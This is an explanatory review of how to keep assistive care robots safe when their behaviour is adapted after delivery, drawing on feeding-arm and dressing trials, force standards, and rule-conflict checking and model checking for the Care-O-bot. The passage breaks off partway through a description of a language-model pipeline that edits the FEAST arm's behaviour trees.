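# The safety of assistive robots whose behaviour changes after deployment

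## Assistive robots whose behaviour changes after delivery

An assistive robot helps a person who is old, ill or disabled with daily tasks such as eating, dressing, fetching things or keeping to a routine. Unlike most machines, assistive robots often cannot leave the factory with their behaviour settled, because the people they help differ widely and each person's abilities change over months and years. Someone with a progressive disease may be able to lean forward for a bite of food in spring but not by autumn. So the person, a relative, the maker or the robot's own learning software changes what the robot does after delivery. But the maker's safety tests cover the robot as it was at delivery. The problem is how to tell whether the altered robot is still safe, preferably before it acts on the change.

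The *care recipient* is the person the robot physically helps, and a *carer* is a relative or paid worker who looks after that person.

### Robots in use and robots in research

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) sorts robots by the help they give. Socially assistive robots offer company, prompts and encouragement. Assistive robots in the narrower sense give physical help with eating, hygiene or moving about. A clinician or carer controls a teleoperated robot from a distance, and service robots carry medicines or disinfect rooms. Robots often fit more than one of these categories.

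Feeding arms are the assistive robots most established in everyday use. Obi, made by the American company DESĪN, is a small table-top arm with a spoon and four bowls. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has hundreds of users in the United States. The version then on sale had two buttons, one to choose a bowl and one to scoop, and the arm followed fixed movements to a preset point near the mouth. Clinicians prescribe Obi, and American veterans' and state health programmes are among those that pay for it. The most recent evidence comes from Fairman's *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device*, a study that DESĪN coordinated and published in August 2026. Fifteen people with severe impairment of both arms completed a one-week trial of the third model, eating at least five meals with it, and the study recorded no adverse events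 or malfunctions. The trial was short and its sponsor sells the device, but few other robots of this kind have been tested as much.

Research arms do much more. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) at Cornell University mounted a seven-jointed arm on a wheelchair or a stand. It switches between a fork, a mug and a mouth wiper by itself, and the care recipient changes the arm's behaviour by speaking or typing. In January 2025 the team took it into the homes of two care recipients, both co-authors, for six meals over five days. About 93 per cent of attempts to bring a bite to the mouth succeeded. Experimenters had to intervene 18 times, mostly because of a damaged marker on the mug and a faulty network.

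ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a mobile manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, in the Durham, New Hampshire, home of Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a brain injury, and his wife Brenda, who uses a wheelchair. Several times a day the robot, a Stretch 4 that the couple call Robbie, prompts Brian to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs the trial. The manufacturer, Hello Robot, sells the Stretch 4 to researchers and developers for $29,950. The company reports that in earlier pilots, people with severe mobility impairments used its robots through a phone app to fetch a drink, close the blinds and feed themselves. According to Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist* page, the robot is not yet for sale for individual use, but the company invites a small number of people to try one at home with its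 engineers and an occupational therapist.

Dressing robots remain in the laboratory. *Dressing in Motion* (September 2026) had nine participants and tested a robot arm that pulls a garment onto a person whose own arm is moving. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) ran 22 trials with each of twelve people, none older than 39, and stopped a trial if the force exceeded 18 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water.

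At the end of 2026, the robots that a care recipient can obtain hardly change after delivery, and the ones that change a lot go into homes with researchers present. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) finds that relatively few robots that handle objects have gone into homes for repeated use. Nanavati (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, similarly complains that most feeding research tests single components under controlled conditions. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that humanoids for the home are still prototypes. Obi's clean record was achieved with fixed movements, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a robot that someone reprograms during a meal.

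Even so, there is commercial pressure to move away from fixed movements. Jenamani and colleagues blame these movements for the poor uptake of earlier feeding machines, several of which have left the market.

### Lasting changes and momentary reactions

The *policy* is the part of the robot's software that turns what the robot senses into actions. An *adaptation* is a lasting change to the robot's behaviour made after delivery by a person, the maker or the robot's own learning.

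Lasting changes in a robot's behaviour differ from its moment-to-moment reactions to circumstances. A robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room, for example, is responding to the noise without any change to its software. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that uses worn sensors to help judge when the person is ready for a bite, and one participant liked that the arm stayed still during conversation. A maker can test such reactions before delivery because the rule that produces them is already in the machine. A rough test for lasting change is whether the robot would behave differently a week later with the same person, chair, food and noise. If it would, somebody or something has adapted it.

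Papers use different terms for these changes. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), the source of the noisy room example, uses "adaptation" mainly for the momentary kind and "customisation" for a change that the user sets explicitly. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-evolution" for something closer to the lasting kind. A change qualifies only if it persists, it comes from experience after deployment, and the robot has some means of starting it. That last condition would exclude a daughter turning up the speed of her father's feeding arm. Her change still counts as an adaptation here, because it makes little difference to safety who made it.

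Some cases are borderline. In the *VoicePilot* study, a language model translated spoken commands into movements of an Obi feeding robot. During a seven-minute feeding session, the researchers gave the model all the earlier commands. A command from the first minute could therefore affect how the arm responded in the sixth, even though nobody had changed a setting. If the robot keeps this record from one meal to the next, it has a memory, and adding to that memory is an adaptation.

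### What can change

Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed robot by five components: its policy, perception, memory, workflow (how it breaks a task into steps) and the software's representation of its body. A slightly different division is more useful for care robots because it is based on what a person could inspect.

| What changes | A care example |
|---|---|
| A setting | A carer moves the speed of a feeding arm from "medium" to "high". |
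| A rule | The arm used to stay near the face after each bite; now it must retract, so that the care recipient can see a companion across the table. |
| A plan | The care recipient wants a sip after every second bite, so the robot now swaps fork and mug throughout the meal. |
| The weights of a neural network | The maker retrains a dressing robot on recordings of people with stiff elbows, which alters the many numbers that determine its movements. |
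| Stored memory | The robot keeps recordings of a new gesture, a long open mouth, as the signal for the next bite. |
| The robot's model of its own body | A carer fits a longer fork, and the software needs a new figure for where the tip is. |

Several of these rules come from real cases. One of the two people in the Cornell trial asked for the retraction rule, and the other recorded the open-mouth gesture because an ordinary open mouth would have set the arm moving during conversation. Robots that don't touch anyone also follow rules. In *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？*, the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) writes that the Marquis household keeps Brian's care routine on the wall, including a hygiene prompt that the robot gives only after he enters the bathroom.

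Some changes are easier for a person to read than others. A speed setting is one of three words, so anyone can compare the old setting with the new one. Retraining may change millions of numbers that mean nothing individually, so the only practical way to learn what has changed is to watch what the robot does.

Nguyen and colleagues stress that a change to one component can affect the others. For example, if a joint turns at half a radian per second and the fork tip is 60 centimetres from its axis, the tip travels at 30 centimetres per second. If a carer then fits a fork ten centimetres longer and leaves the joint's speed setting unchanged, the tip travels at 35 centimetres per second, which is a sixth faster near the user's face.

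### A fast loop, a slow loop and the check between them

A robot that adapts runs in two loops. In the fast loop, which operates over milliseconds to seconds according to Nguyen and colleagues, the robot senses and acts while its software stays fixed. If xₜ is the sensor data at time t and πₙ is the policy after n adaptations, the robot's action is aₜ = πₙ(xₜ), and n stays the same throughout a meal.

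The slow loop changes the software. It takes the robot's whole current state, sₙ, and the experience since the last change, eₙ, and produces a candidate for the next version:

sₙ₊₁ = E(sₙ, eₙ)

E is whatever makes the change, such as a training procedure or a language model that edits settings. The full formula also has a term for tuning E itself. In this scheme, the candidate goes into service only if it falls inside an "admissible region", the set of changes acceptable from the present state. A *pre-execution check* is a test of this kind that a proposed adaptation must pass before the robot acts on it.

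Nguyen and colleagues say the slow loop takes hours to months, but in care it can be much quicker. The Cornell arm accepts requests during a meal. A language model turns each request into proposed edits, the software checks them, and they either take effect or produce a report of failure. The loops differ in whether the software changes, and the kind of change determines how long the slow loop takes and how much checking is possible. Someone who asks for a quicker arm expects to notice the difference by the next bite, which leaves seconds for checking. Deploying a retrained network can wait overnight, or for a month of trials.

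While a candidate update is being checked, the robot keeps using the old version. That is usually the cautious choice, but the old version may no longer be safe for this person. One participant in the Cornell interviews expected to "keep updating the robot with the progression of the disease". If swallowing has become harder, the existing feeding speed is dangerous, and a week-long check prolongs that danger by a week.

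### What a guarantee can rest on

A *guarantee* is a statement that, under stated assumptions, some harm cannot happen or has at most a stated probability. The assumptions are part of the guarantee and depend on the evidence behind it.

- A check of rules can show that a changed program never breaks a stated rule, provided that the rule captures the danger and the program's steps work as described.
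- A probability computed from a model can show how likely harm is under a changed plan, if the model's figures for the person and the robot are right.
- A bound from trials can show, with a stated level of confidence, that a robot fails no more often than a certain rate in conditions like those of the trials.
- A limit enforced during motion can keep speed or force under a ceiling whatever the policy commands, as long as the sensors and the limiting component work.

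To show how often a robot will fail, its error rate has to be multiplied by the number of movements it makes. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time, which still makes 100 mistakes a day. A feeding arm moves less. In the Cornell trial, the five meals of solid food averaged about 24 attempts to pick up a bite, so three such meals a day would take about 27,000 attempts a year. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 attempts would affect one person two or three times a year.

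### "Go faster"

A care recipient may tell a robotic feeding arm to go faster partway through a meal. At the first evaluation meal in the Cornell trial, for example, the participant with multiple sclerosis told the arm, "Feed me as fast as you can."

A request to speed up feeding is reasonable but hard to carry out, because it does not specify what should go faster. The Cornell program for picking up a bite has three adjustable settings: the speed of movement (low, medium or high), the wait before the robot continues unprompted (5 to 100 seconds) and whether it first asks the person to confirm. Moving faster, waiting less or skipping the confirmation would each shorten the meal, but the risks differ. A faster arm hits harder if something goes wrong, a shorter wait may bring food before the person has swallowed the last mouthful, and skipping the confirmation removes a chance to refuse.

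People also prefer different speeds. In interviews before the trial, one care recipient wanted the arm to move as fast as it could, except perhaps just before it reached the head. Another had a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck, and had to eat slowly.

The software then has to interpret the request. Padmanabha and colleagues first let their language model set any joint speed from 0 to 80 degrees per second, which made the arm's speed unpredictable to users. They replaced the range with a scale from 0 to 5. Even so, only six of the eleven older adults who tried to get a single scoop delivered quickly succeeded with their first command. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, and a current one would very likely make fewer mistakes. A better model would still have to determine which tasks a request applies to. When the Cornell participant asked to end each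 sip with a button, the software applied the button to the fork and the wiper as well. In the same way, a request to "go faster" while eating potato wedges could also speed up the mug.

Raising the speed setting is only one way for a feeding robot to make a meal quicker. A new rule could allow high speed only while the fork is well away from the face. The maker could retrain the policy on quicker movements. The plan could also change so that the arm loads the next forkful while the person is still chewing, then approaches the mouth as slowly as before.

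## What safety means for a person who cannot move out of the way

A healthy adult can lean back when a feeding robot moves a fork towards them too fast. Many care recipients cannot, so the same fault is more dangerous to them.

*Harm* is injury or damage to health, and a *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a utensil pressed too hard into the mouth. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under ISO 12100, the general machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization, that probability depends on how much a person is exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and how far the person can avoid or limit the harm. *Physical vulnerability* is the inability to avoid or limit harm.

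Suppose a fault sends a robot arm towards someone's face once in 10,000 movements. If a factory worker dodges nine times in ten, the arm hits the worker once in 100,000 movements. If the person cannot turn their head, the arm hits them ten times as often.

### What the person may be unable to do

Dodging a robot takes some movement of the head or trunk. One of the two participants in the Cornell trial of the feeding robot FEAST has a spinal cord injury and can hardly move his head or neck. Because he cannot lean forward for a bite, the robot has to put the food inside his mouth. The same injury makes it hard for him to pull away.

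A user can push the robot's arm aside with little force while it is in its yielding mode. Jenamani and colleagues count this as a safeguard, but it is little use to someone who cannot move their own arms.

A person may also be unable to call out or give a command. In Nanavati's study at the University of Washington, six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with a robot arm in a cafeteria, office or conference room. One controlled it by voice through his phone, so he could not give it commands while chewing. Another used a mouth joystick and clicked by sucking air through a straw, which can cause choking when there is food in the mouth. Both had an emergency button within reach, but their ordinary controls were least usable just after the robot had fed them.

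*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that gradually slows down when the wearer reports pain, and abandons the task if necessary. This protects only people who can feel the strain and say so. Some people cannot feel pressure or pain, for example below a spinal cord injury.

A person who cannot move out of a robot's way may also not notice that its behaviour has changed. Users in the Cornell trial often forgot which settings they had chosen and which gesture the robot was waiting for. When one user asked the arm to bring everything as close as possible, the software reported a new distance of "0.07 units", meaning seven centimetres. The other user could not check the screen while the wiper was at his mouth. Such messages may not help someone with dementia at all.

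These abilities vary independently, so a safeguard that suits one person can fail another. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes tests at Georgia Tech of a feeding system that used a PR2, a large two-armed robot on wheels. One participant had numb fingers and wanted physical buttons instead of the touchscreen, while another, who had weak hands, preferred the touchscreen.

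### Hazards of feeding, dressing and moving about

The most serious hazard in feeding is choking, or food entering the airway when the person cannot cough it out. A robot can contribute by bringing too much food or bringing it too soon. Park and colleagues tested their robot with Henry Evans, who cannot speak and has difficulty chewing and swallowing, and as a precaution they sat him upright and gave him yogurt. They also suggested that future robots have an alarm to call a carer. The eight other disabled people in their evaluation had no trouble eating the food on offer, so their results provide little evidence about choking.

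Head movement is another hazard, because a robot aims at where it last located the mouth. By default, the Cornell arm measures the head's position once and moves to a fixed distance outside the mouth. When feeding inside the mouth, it tracks the head throughout. The Georgia Tech robot placed the tip of the utensil four centimetres inside the mouth and, after the first successful bite, reused the stored mouth position to save time. It then relied on its monitoring to detect head movement.

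Face detection can also go wrong without any movement. The man with the mouth joystick later used the Washington arm at home for ten meals over five days. Reflections from his forehead made the software detect faces in the wrong place, so he had a carer put a cap on him. In some lighting he did not want the arm to approach by itself because he feared it "nearing my eyes".

During dressing, cloth carries the robot's pull to parts of the body that the robot is not touching. A sleeve that snags at the wrist can strain the shoulder, and a limit on the pulling force does not determine how much, because the turning effect on a joint is the force multiplied by its distance from the joint. At 18 newtons, the cut-off in one of the dressing trials described earlier, a sideways pull produces 10.8 newton-metres at the shoulder if it acts 60 centimetres away, and 3.6 newton-metres if it acts 20 centimetres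 away. Someone with a stiff or partly dislocated shoulder may not tolerate either.

Engineers look for such dangers with a *hazard analysis*, a structured search for what could go wrong. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, examined how well the usual methods cope with dressing. One such method, SHARD, takes each step of a task and asks what would follow if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in amount. Take the step in which a robot pulls a sleeve over the elbow:

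- If the pull comes early, the hand may still be caught in the cuff.
- If it comes late, the person has to hold up a tired arm.
- If it is too strong, the cloth drags on the shoulder.
- If the robot skips it and starts on the other sleeve, the first arm stays pinned.

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues accept that such methods have worked for years. But they object that close physical care involves so many situations, and so much uncertainty about what people will do, that it is hard to cover everything with these methods in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. Caleb-Solly (2022), one of the co-authors, lists distraction first among human factors in dressing. A person who turns to answer a question may move the arm that the robot is dressing. An adaptation makes the coverage problem worse because a new order of steps can create combinations that the original analysis did not cover.

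The main hazard when a robot helps a person move about is a fall. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues class both dressing and sit-to-stand assistance, in which a robot helps someone rise from a chair, as tasks that need continuous contact. When a robot helps someone stand, too little force can be as dangerous as too much, because the person is relying on the robot for support. A robot that only fetches things can still cause a fall by standing in the way or trailing a cable.

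### Where force limits come from

The best-known limits on contact between robots and people come from factories. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people, and the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, incorporated it. The specification's pressure limits are based on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits come from a review of earlier research. For the face, the specification limits sustained force to 65 newtons, about the weight of 6.5 kilograms, and pressure to 110 newtons per square centimetre.

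A robot pressing a fork against skin reaches the pressure limit long before the force limit, because pressure is force divided by area and the tines touch very little skin. If each of four tines touches one square millimetre, the total area is 0.04 square centimetres. A push of 4 newtons would then produce 100 newtons per square centimetre, and a push of 65 newtons would produce more than 1,600.

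The Washington arm stops at much lower forces than the specification allows. Nanavati set the limit at 1 newton when the arm approaches the face, about 50 newtons when it picks up food, and 4 newtons otherwise. These limits are sensible, but they protect the person only if the software switches between them at the right moment. If a later change left the 50-newton limit active near the face, the arm could push about fifty times as hard as intended.

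Limits based on when healthy adults feel pain are a poor guide to what injures a frail person. Old skin can tear and brittle bone can break under loads that would not harm a younger adult. Someone without sensation feels no pain to warn them of an injury. Even light pressure can cause a sore if it lasts for hours. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues complained in 2021 that regulation mainly covered industrial robots and largely neglected direct, continuous contact. For example, ISO/TS 15066 requires designers to prevent contact with the face wherever reasonably practicable, but a feeding robot has to bring a utensil to the face.

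The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, leaves the manufacturer to set the permissible contact force through a risk assessment. To meet that requirement, Jenamani and colleagues cite ISO 12100 and the industrial robot standard, so they still rely on factory safety guidance. A limit suited to a particular care recipient would have to be based on what a clinician knows about that person's skin, bones and sensation, and someone would have to revise it as these changed.

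### When stopping is dangerous

A *fallback state* is the state a robot enters when something goes wrong, such as stopping, retracting or yielding to touch. Stopping usually works in a factory because the worker can walk away, but in care it can keep a person who cannot move away in danger.

If a robot arm stops with its brakes on while its fork is in a person's mouth, the arm is rigid, and a cough or spasm will move the person's head against a fork that stays still. Pulling the fork out may drag it against clenched teeth. Letting the arm give way when pushed is gentler, provided that it can still hold up its own weight.

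A force limit can even prevent a robot from backing away from what it is pressing on. During one meal in the Washington study, the fork hit the plate and the arm failed to lift it out. The arm was pressing harder than its threshold allowed, so every later movement failed too, including those that would have relieved the pressure. Researchers lifted the arm by hand while the participant told it to move away. The same rule could have held the fork against someone's lip. The team afterwards added a routine that raises the arm by a centimetre after such a failure.

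Stopping partway can also be unsafe during dressing. When Rafiq and colleagues' robot detects a snag, it asks the wearer for help, tries to free the cloth by changing its path, or aborts. In their model of the task, an aborted attempt ends with the robot's arm returning to its home position. If the wearer has one arm in a sleeve, that is safe only if the gripper has released the garment. If the robot freezes instead, the wearer is left attached to it, perhaps with an arm in the air.

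A robot that yields to touch is dangerous for someone leaning on it to stand up. It has to hold firm until the person is sitting or has another support.

Cutting the power is also risky, because an unpowered arm can drop. The PR2 has springs that slow the fall. Its physical stop button cuts power to the motors, but its on-screen stop button sends the arm back to where the current step began, so a person who presses it sees the robot move. The Cornell arm fell just after giving one participant a drink, while its software was switching controllers, and another fall ended a different meal early. The team suspected a voltage drop.

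An adaptation can therefore make a fallback state unsafe without altering it. The man who used the Washington arm at home moved its "resting" position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork straight to his mouth. This let him feed himself with one button when face detection failed. The solution was ingenious for someone who was watching the arm closely, but for someone who presses buttons by accident, a single mistaken press could bring the fork to their face.

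### The physical safeguards on FEAST

Jenamani and colleagues gave FEAST several layers of protection. Some are mechanical, but most rely on software that a later change could affect.

| Safeguard | What it does | After a software change |
|---|---|---|
| Breakaway fork holder | Snaps at a weak point under excess force, leaving only the fork tip in the mouth | Still works |
| Soft fork, straw and wiper | Reduce the harm from contact | Still work, unless someone fits a harder tool |
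| Compliant control | Lets the arm give way during feeding inside the mouth | Works if the change leaves this controller and its settings alone |
| Collision monitoring | Compares the measured turning forces in the joints with predicted ones | Works if the predictions still fit the arm and its tool |
| Head-position limits | Put the robot in a safety state if it detects a face outside the user's range of movement | Work if the limits still fit the person and nobody has loosened them |
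| Emergency stops | Let the user or an experimenter put the robot in a safety state | Work if that state is still safe |
| Watchdog | Checks the sensors and emergency stops, and triggers the safety state if one fails | Works while it is running, but may miss a bad decision based on good sensor data |

Without the head-position limits, the robot might detect the face of a carer standing behind the care recipient and try to feed the carer instead.

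Even the mechanical protection depends on people leaving it in place. The participant with multiple sclerosis used a metal fork for all three of her meals, although the paper names the silicone fork as a safety measure. At her first meal, the experimenters also lowered the minimum distance between utensil and mouth from seven centimetres to six, because she could not eat comfortably otherwise. That was probably the right decision, since the robot cannot feed someone who cannot reach the utensil, but it shows that people can adapt safety limits too.

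A safeguard can also keep working but protect less. The Washington arm has a watchdog that checks it 60 times a second, and the arm stops if no all-clear arrives for half a second. The arm approached the mouth at up to 12 centimetres per second, so it could travel 6 centimetres in that half second. If someone doubled the speed without changing the watchdog, the distance would double to 12 centimetres.

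### Failures in real meals

The published feeding trials differ in who ate and in what counted as a failure, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Trial | Who ate | Amount | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, 2017 | The paper's first author, who is able-bodied | 444 runs over 22 days | 16 failed runs |
| Georgia Tech, 2017–18 | Eight people with motor impairments | 100 attempts | One, after an accidental press of the stop button |
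| University of Washington, published 2025 | Six people with motor impairments | Six meals, 137 bites | 24 interventions by researchers; users resolved 47 other problems |
| Cornell, 2025 | Two care recipients | Six meals | 18 interventions by experimenters |

The Georgia Tech figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 16 failures, 3.6 per cent of the runs, included a camera fault, false alarms, tool collisions and a system freeze. They happened to a man who could have leaned out of the way. The later success rate was higher, at 99 in 100, but an experimenter stood by with a stop button throughout.

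Researchers stepped in an average of four times per meal in the Washington trial and three times in the Cornell trial. At three meals a day, that would mean nine to twelve calls for help daily. The Washington totals leave out the 45 times the arm failed to pick up a bite, and the Cornell figure leaves out the meal that the team abandoned after the arm fell.

Most of these problems were nuisances, such as a misaligned fork, a lost network connection or a pop-up that covered the controls. A few could have hurt someone. The first Washington participant pressed "back" by mistake after a bite. The arm withdrew, and then an automatic setting immediately returned it to his face. In other meals, the fork stayed at or near a participant's face for a minute or two during conversation, once because she had forgotten she had to send it away.

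The Washington arm twice made an unexpectedly large swinging movement. The first time, a researcher pressed the emergency stop, but it did not register, so a colleague shut down the control software. The second time, the participant pressed the button and the arm stopped at once. The team later replaced the button's worn adapter. Five of the six people who ate with this robot agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe, but a user cannot see that an adapter has worn out.

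### Failing to help is also a harm

The Washington team prevented further large swings by making the software reject any plan in which the joints turned too far. At a later meal, the arm was in an awkward position after picking up a bite. The only plan the software found in the time allowed involved a large swing, so the new rule blocked it. A researcher had to stop the program, loosen the limit and restart. Without a researcher in the room, the participant would have been stuck with a loaded fork he could not reach.

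A missed meal, an undelivered drink or an hour half-dressed in a cold room can damage a person's health, particularly if no carer is due for some time. If safety meant only avoiding contact injuries, the safest robot would be one that never moved. Rafiq and colleagues avoid this by requiring the robot to abort fewer than 10 per cent of dressing attempts and complete at least 90 per cent. They also assign a penalty of 5 to an aborted attempt and 10 to an undetected snag. The numbers are a judgement, but they make explicit the trade-off between stopping and missing a snag.

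Alarms involve the same trade-off. Park and colleagues built a detector that stopped the robot when its sensor readings looked unusual. For the trial with eight disabled people, they made it less sensitive to avoid false alarms and relied on the experimenter instead. That was reasonable in a laboratory, but at home the choice would be between more interrupted meals and more missed dangers.

Too much help can also do harm. Park and colleagues warn that people may stop using abilities they still have, and that their health may suffer from inactivity. A robot that learns to bring the fork closer and closer would make each meal easier, but the person would no longer make the small daily effort of leaning forward.

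### One change, two people

The two people in the Cornell interviews who wanted opposite speeds show why the same adaptation needs a different judgement for each user.

For the person who wanted a fast arm, the main danger is a collision. An arm's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so an arm moving 50% faster carries 2.25 times the energy. FEAST's safeguards directly address this hazard, as does the slower final approach the person wanted. If this person can also turn away and reach the stop button, the change may well be acceptable.

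Even a gentle arm could harm the person with the tracheostomy by bringing food too soon. No force limit would stop it, the fork holder would stay intact and the watchdog would detect no fault. A tracheostomy can also make it hard to speak, so the person may be unable to object. The Cornell robot's default signal for bringing food is an open mouth, but the person may be coughing or trying to breathe.

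Two settings can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose this person needs 40 seconds between mouthfuls. The arm waits 15 seconds after each bite and takes another 30 to fetch the next, so the gap is 45 seconds. If a carer then increases the speed without changing the waiting time, and fetching takes only 15 seconds, the gap falls to 30 seconds, which is 10 seconds less than the person needs. Both settings are still within their permitted ranges.

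## Checking changes to rules and settings before they take effect

Some care robots follow instructions that a person can read, such as "if the doorbell rings, go to the hall". When someone changes one of these instructions, software can compare the new version with the robot's other instructions before the robot acts on it. A more thorough comparison can rule out more dangers, but its result is harder to explain to the person who asked for the change.

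### How one rule can silence another

Much of this research used Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray, made by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA. Researchers from the universities of Hertfordshire and Liverpool worked with it in the Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house near the Hertfordshire campus. More than 60 sensors in the house monitor doors, taps, furniture and appliances.

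Care-O-bot's behaviours are if-then rules. A condition can be about the present (the fridge door is open), the recent past (the doorbell rang in the last ten seconds) or the robot's own records (it has reminded the resident about medicine in the last four hours). Each rule has a priority. If the conditions of several rules hold at once, the robot runs the one with the highest priority. If the priorities are equal, it runs whichever rule its database returns first, which can vary.

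A carer or resident can add rules through a program called teachMe, by choosing what the robot should do and then when it should do it. The new rule may stop an old one from running, or it may never run. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) gives exact definitions of these conflicts. Here P(b) is the set of conditions of a behaviour b, and π(b) is its priority.

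- b₁ *overrides* b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) > π(b₂). Whenever b₂ could run, b₁ could run too, and b₁ wins.
- b₁ *interferes* with b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) = π(b₂). When the conditions of b₂ hold, either rule may run.
- If b₁ has all the conditions of b₂ and possibly others, so that P(b₂) ⊆ P(b₁), then b₁ *potentially overrides* b₂ when its priority is higher, and *potentially interferes* with it when the priorities are equal. It can get in the way only when its extra conditions also hold.

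In their example, rule B24, with priority 30, sends the robot to the kitchen if the fridge door is open. Someone then adds rule B37, with priority 10. If the fridge door is open and a person is on the sofa, B37 sends the robot to that person to announce that the door is open. Whenever B37's conditions are met, B24's condition is met too, and B24 has the higher priority, so it overrides B37 and the person never hears the announcement. If both rules had priority 10, B24 would interfere with B37, and the robot might or might not make the announcement.

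The same conflict could cause someone to miss their medicine. Suppose a rule with priority 10 tells the robot to remind a woman about her tablets at eight in the evening if she is on the sofa. Her son adds a rule with priority 30 that tells the robot to bring her the tray if she is on the sofa. His rule overrides the reminder, so at eight o'clock the robot brings the tray and never mentions the tablets. The robot moves gently and its sensors detect no fault, and the son has no reason to think he has affected the medicine rule.

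In practice, teachMe gives all new rules the same priority so that users don't have to set priorities themselves. If the reminder and the tray rule had equal priority, the reminder might come on some evenings and not others, and a family could take even longer to notice the fault.

Koay and colleagues' checker compares a new rule with all the existing ones in less than a second. If it finds a conflict, it shows the person both rules and the conditions they share, and offers ways to change the rules or ignore the conflict.

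The comparison misses some conflicts because it treats conditions only as labels. Suppose the reminder applies when the woman is in the kitchen between 10 and 11, and a higher-priority rule applies when she is in the kitchen in the morning. The second rule always blocks the first, but neither rule's set of labels contains the other's, so the checker gives no warning. Koay and colleagues propose testing instead whether one rule's conditions logically imply the other's. That would catch this conflict once someone had defined "morning".

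The checker also compares only two rules at a time, so it can miss conflicts among three. If one high-priority rule applies whenever the television is on and another applies whenever it is off, together they block the reminder completely, though neither does so alone.

### Whether people understand the warnings

Koay and colleagues tested the checker with 20 people aged 26 to 69. The participants played newly hired technicians setting up the robot for a fictional older woman called Ethel. Their instructions contained two deliberate conflicts. In one, the robot had to go to the kitchen when the kettle was on, but also had to ask whether Ethel was making tea and go to the sofa. Each participant had the checker switched on for one conflict and off for the other.

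On a five-point scale, average agreement that the system helped to resolve inconsistencies was 4.0 with the checker and 3.3 without it. Average agreement that it helped people understand how behaviours can interfere was 4.45 with the checker and 3.8 without it. Ratings of general usability barely differed. The eight participants who had programmed robots before did not differ significantly from the other twelve, but the study could easily have missed a difference between such small groups.

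The results on the warnings are encouraging, but they are people's opinions, and the study did not measure how often they repaired a conflict correctly. The participants were students, university staff and other volunteers, and Koay and colleagues want future studies to include older adults and people with dementia. The checker warns people about a bad rule, but anyone can ignore the warning and add the rule anyway.

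### Searching every state

*Model checking* is an automatic search through every state of a mathematical model to see whether a stated property holds. For Care-O-bot, a state would include the values of the sensors, the robot's records and the rule that is running. One useful property is that whenever a reminder is due, the robot eventually gives it. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is

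□(due → ◇given)

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". If the property fails, the model checker produces a *counterexample*, a sequence of states that ends in the failure. Such a search would find the pair of television rules, because it considers all the rules together.

The same researchers had already used model checkers on Care-O-bot. Dixon, Webster and colleagues (2014), in *The fridge door is open*, translated the robot's rules by hand into a model for checking. Events such as the doorbell ringing could happen at any time in the model, so the results did not depend on a guess about the resident's habits. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, described the robot and its surroundings in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together. Software translated that description for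 a model checker, which they used to test four properties.

Building a model by hand is a serious obstacle when the rules keep changing, because an expert would have to repeat the work after every change. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that removes much of that work by automatically translating a set of Care-O-bot rules into a model.

Even with automatic translation, the number of states grows very quickly. Sixty sensors with two values each have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion billion. Modellers therefore leave out detail, and model checkers handle large groups of states together. The result applies only to what remains in the model. If the model assumes that the sofa sensor always works, the search will not find the evening when the sensor sticks and the reminder never comes. (Other models attach probabilities to such faults, to calculate how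 likely a failure is.)

Koay and colleagues had these tools available but chose a simpler comparison for teachMe because they thought counterexamples would be too hard to explain to users. A counterexample might list dozens of sensor values at each of several steps, and the user would have to work out which ones mattered. A screen showing two rules and their shared condition is much easier to read. The choice was reasonable in 2021, but the simpler comparison misses conflicts that only a full search finds. A current language model could probably explain a counterexample in plain words. The rule would still have to pass the model checker, so a poor explanation might confuse the user but would not let a bad rule through.

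### From a spoken request to an edited program

Cornell's feeding arm, FEAST, uses *behaviour trees*, which are branching programs of small steps and conditions that a robot follows in order. Jenamani and colleagues gave each step and setting a readable name and description so that a language model could edit the trees at a user's request. Each request goes through five stages.

1. The language model, GPT-4o in the trials, receives the request, the current trees and a short account of the situation. It returns a list of proposed edits in a fixed format.
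2. Ordinary software checks the form of the edits: whether the format is right, and whether the named steps and settings exist. If not, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to three times.
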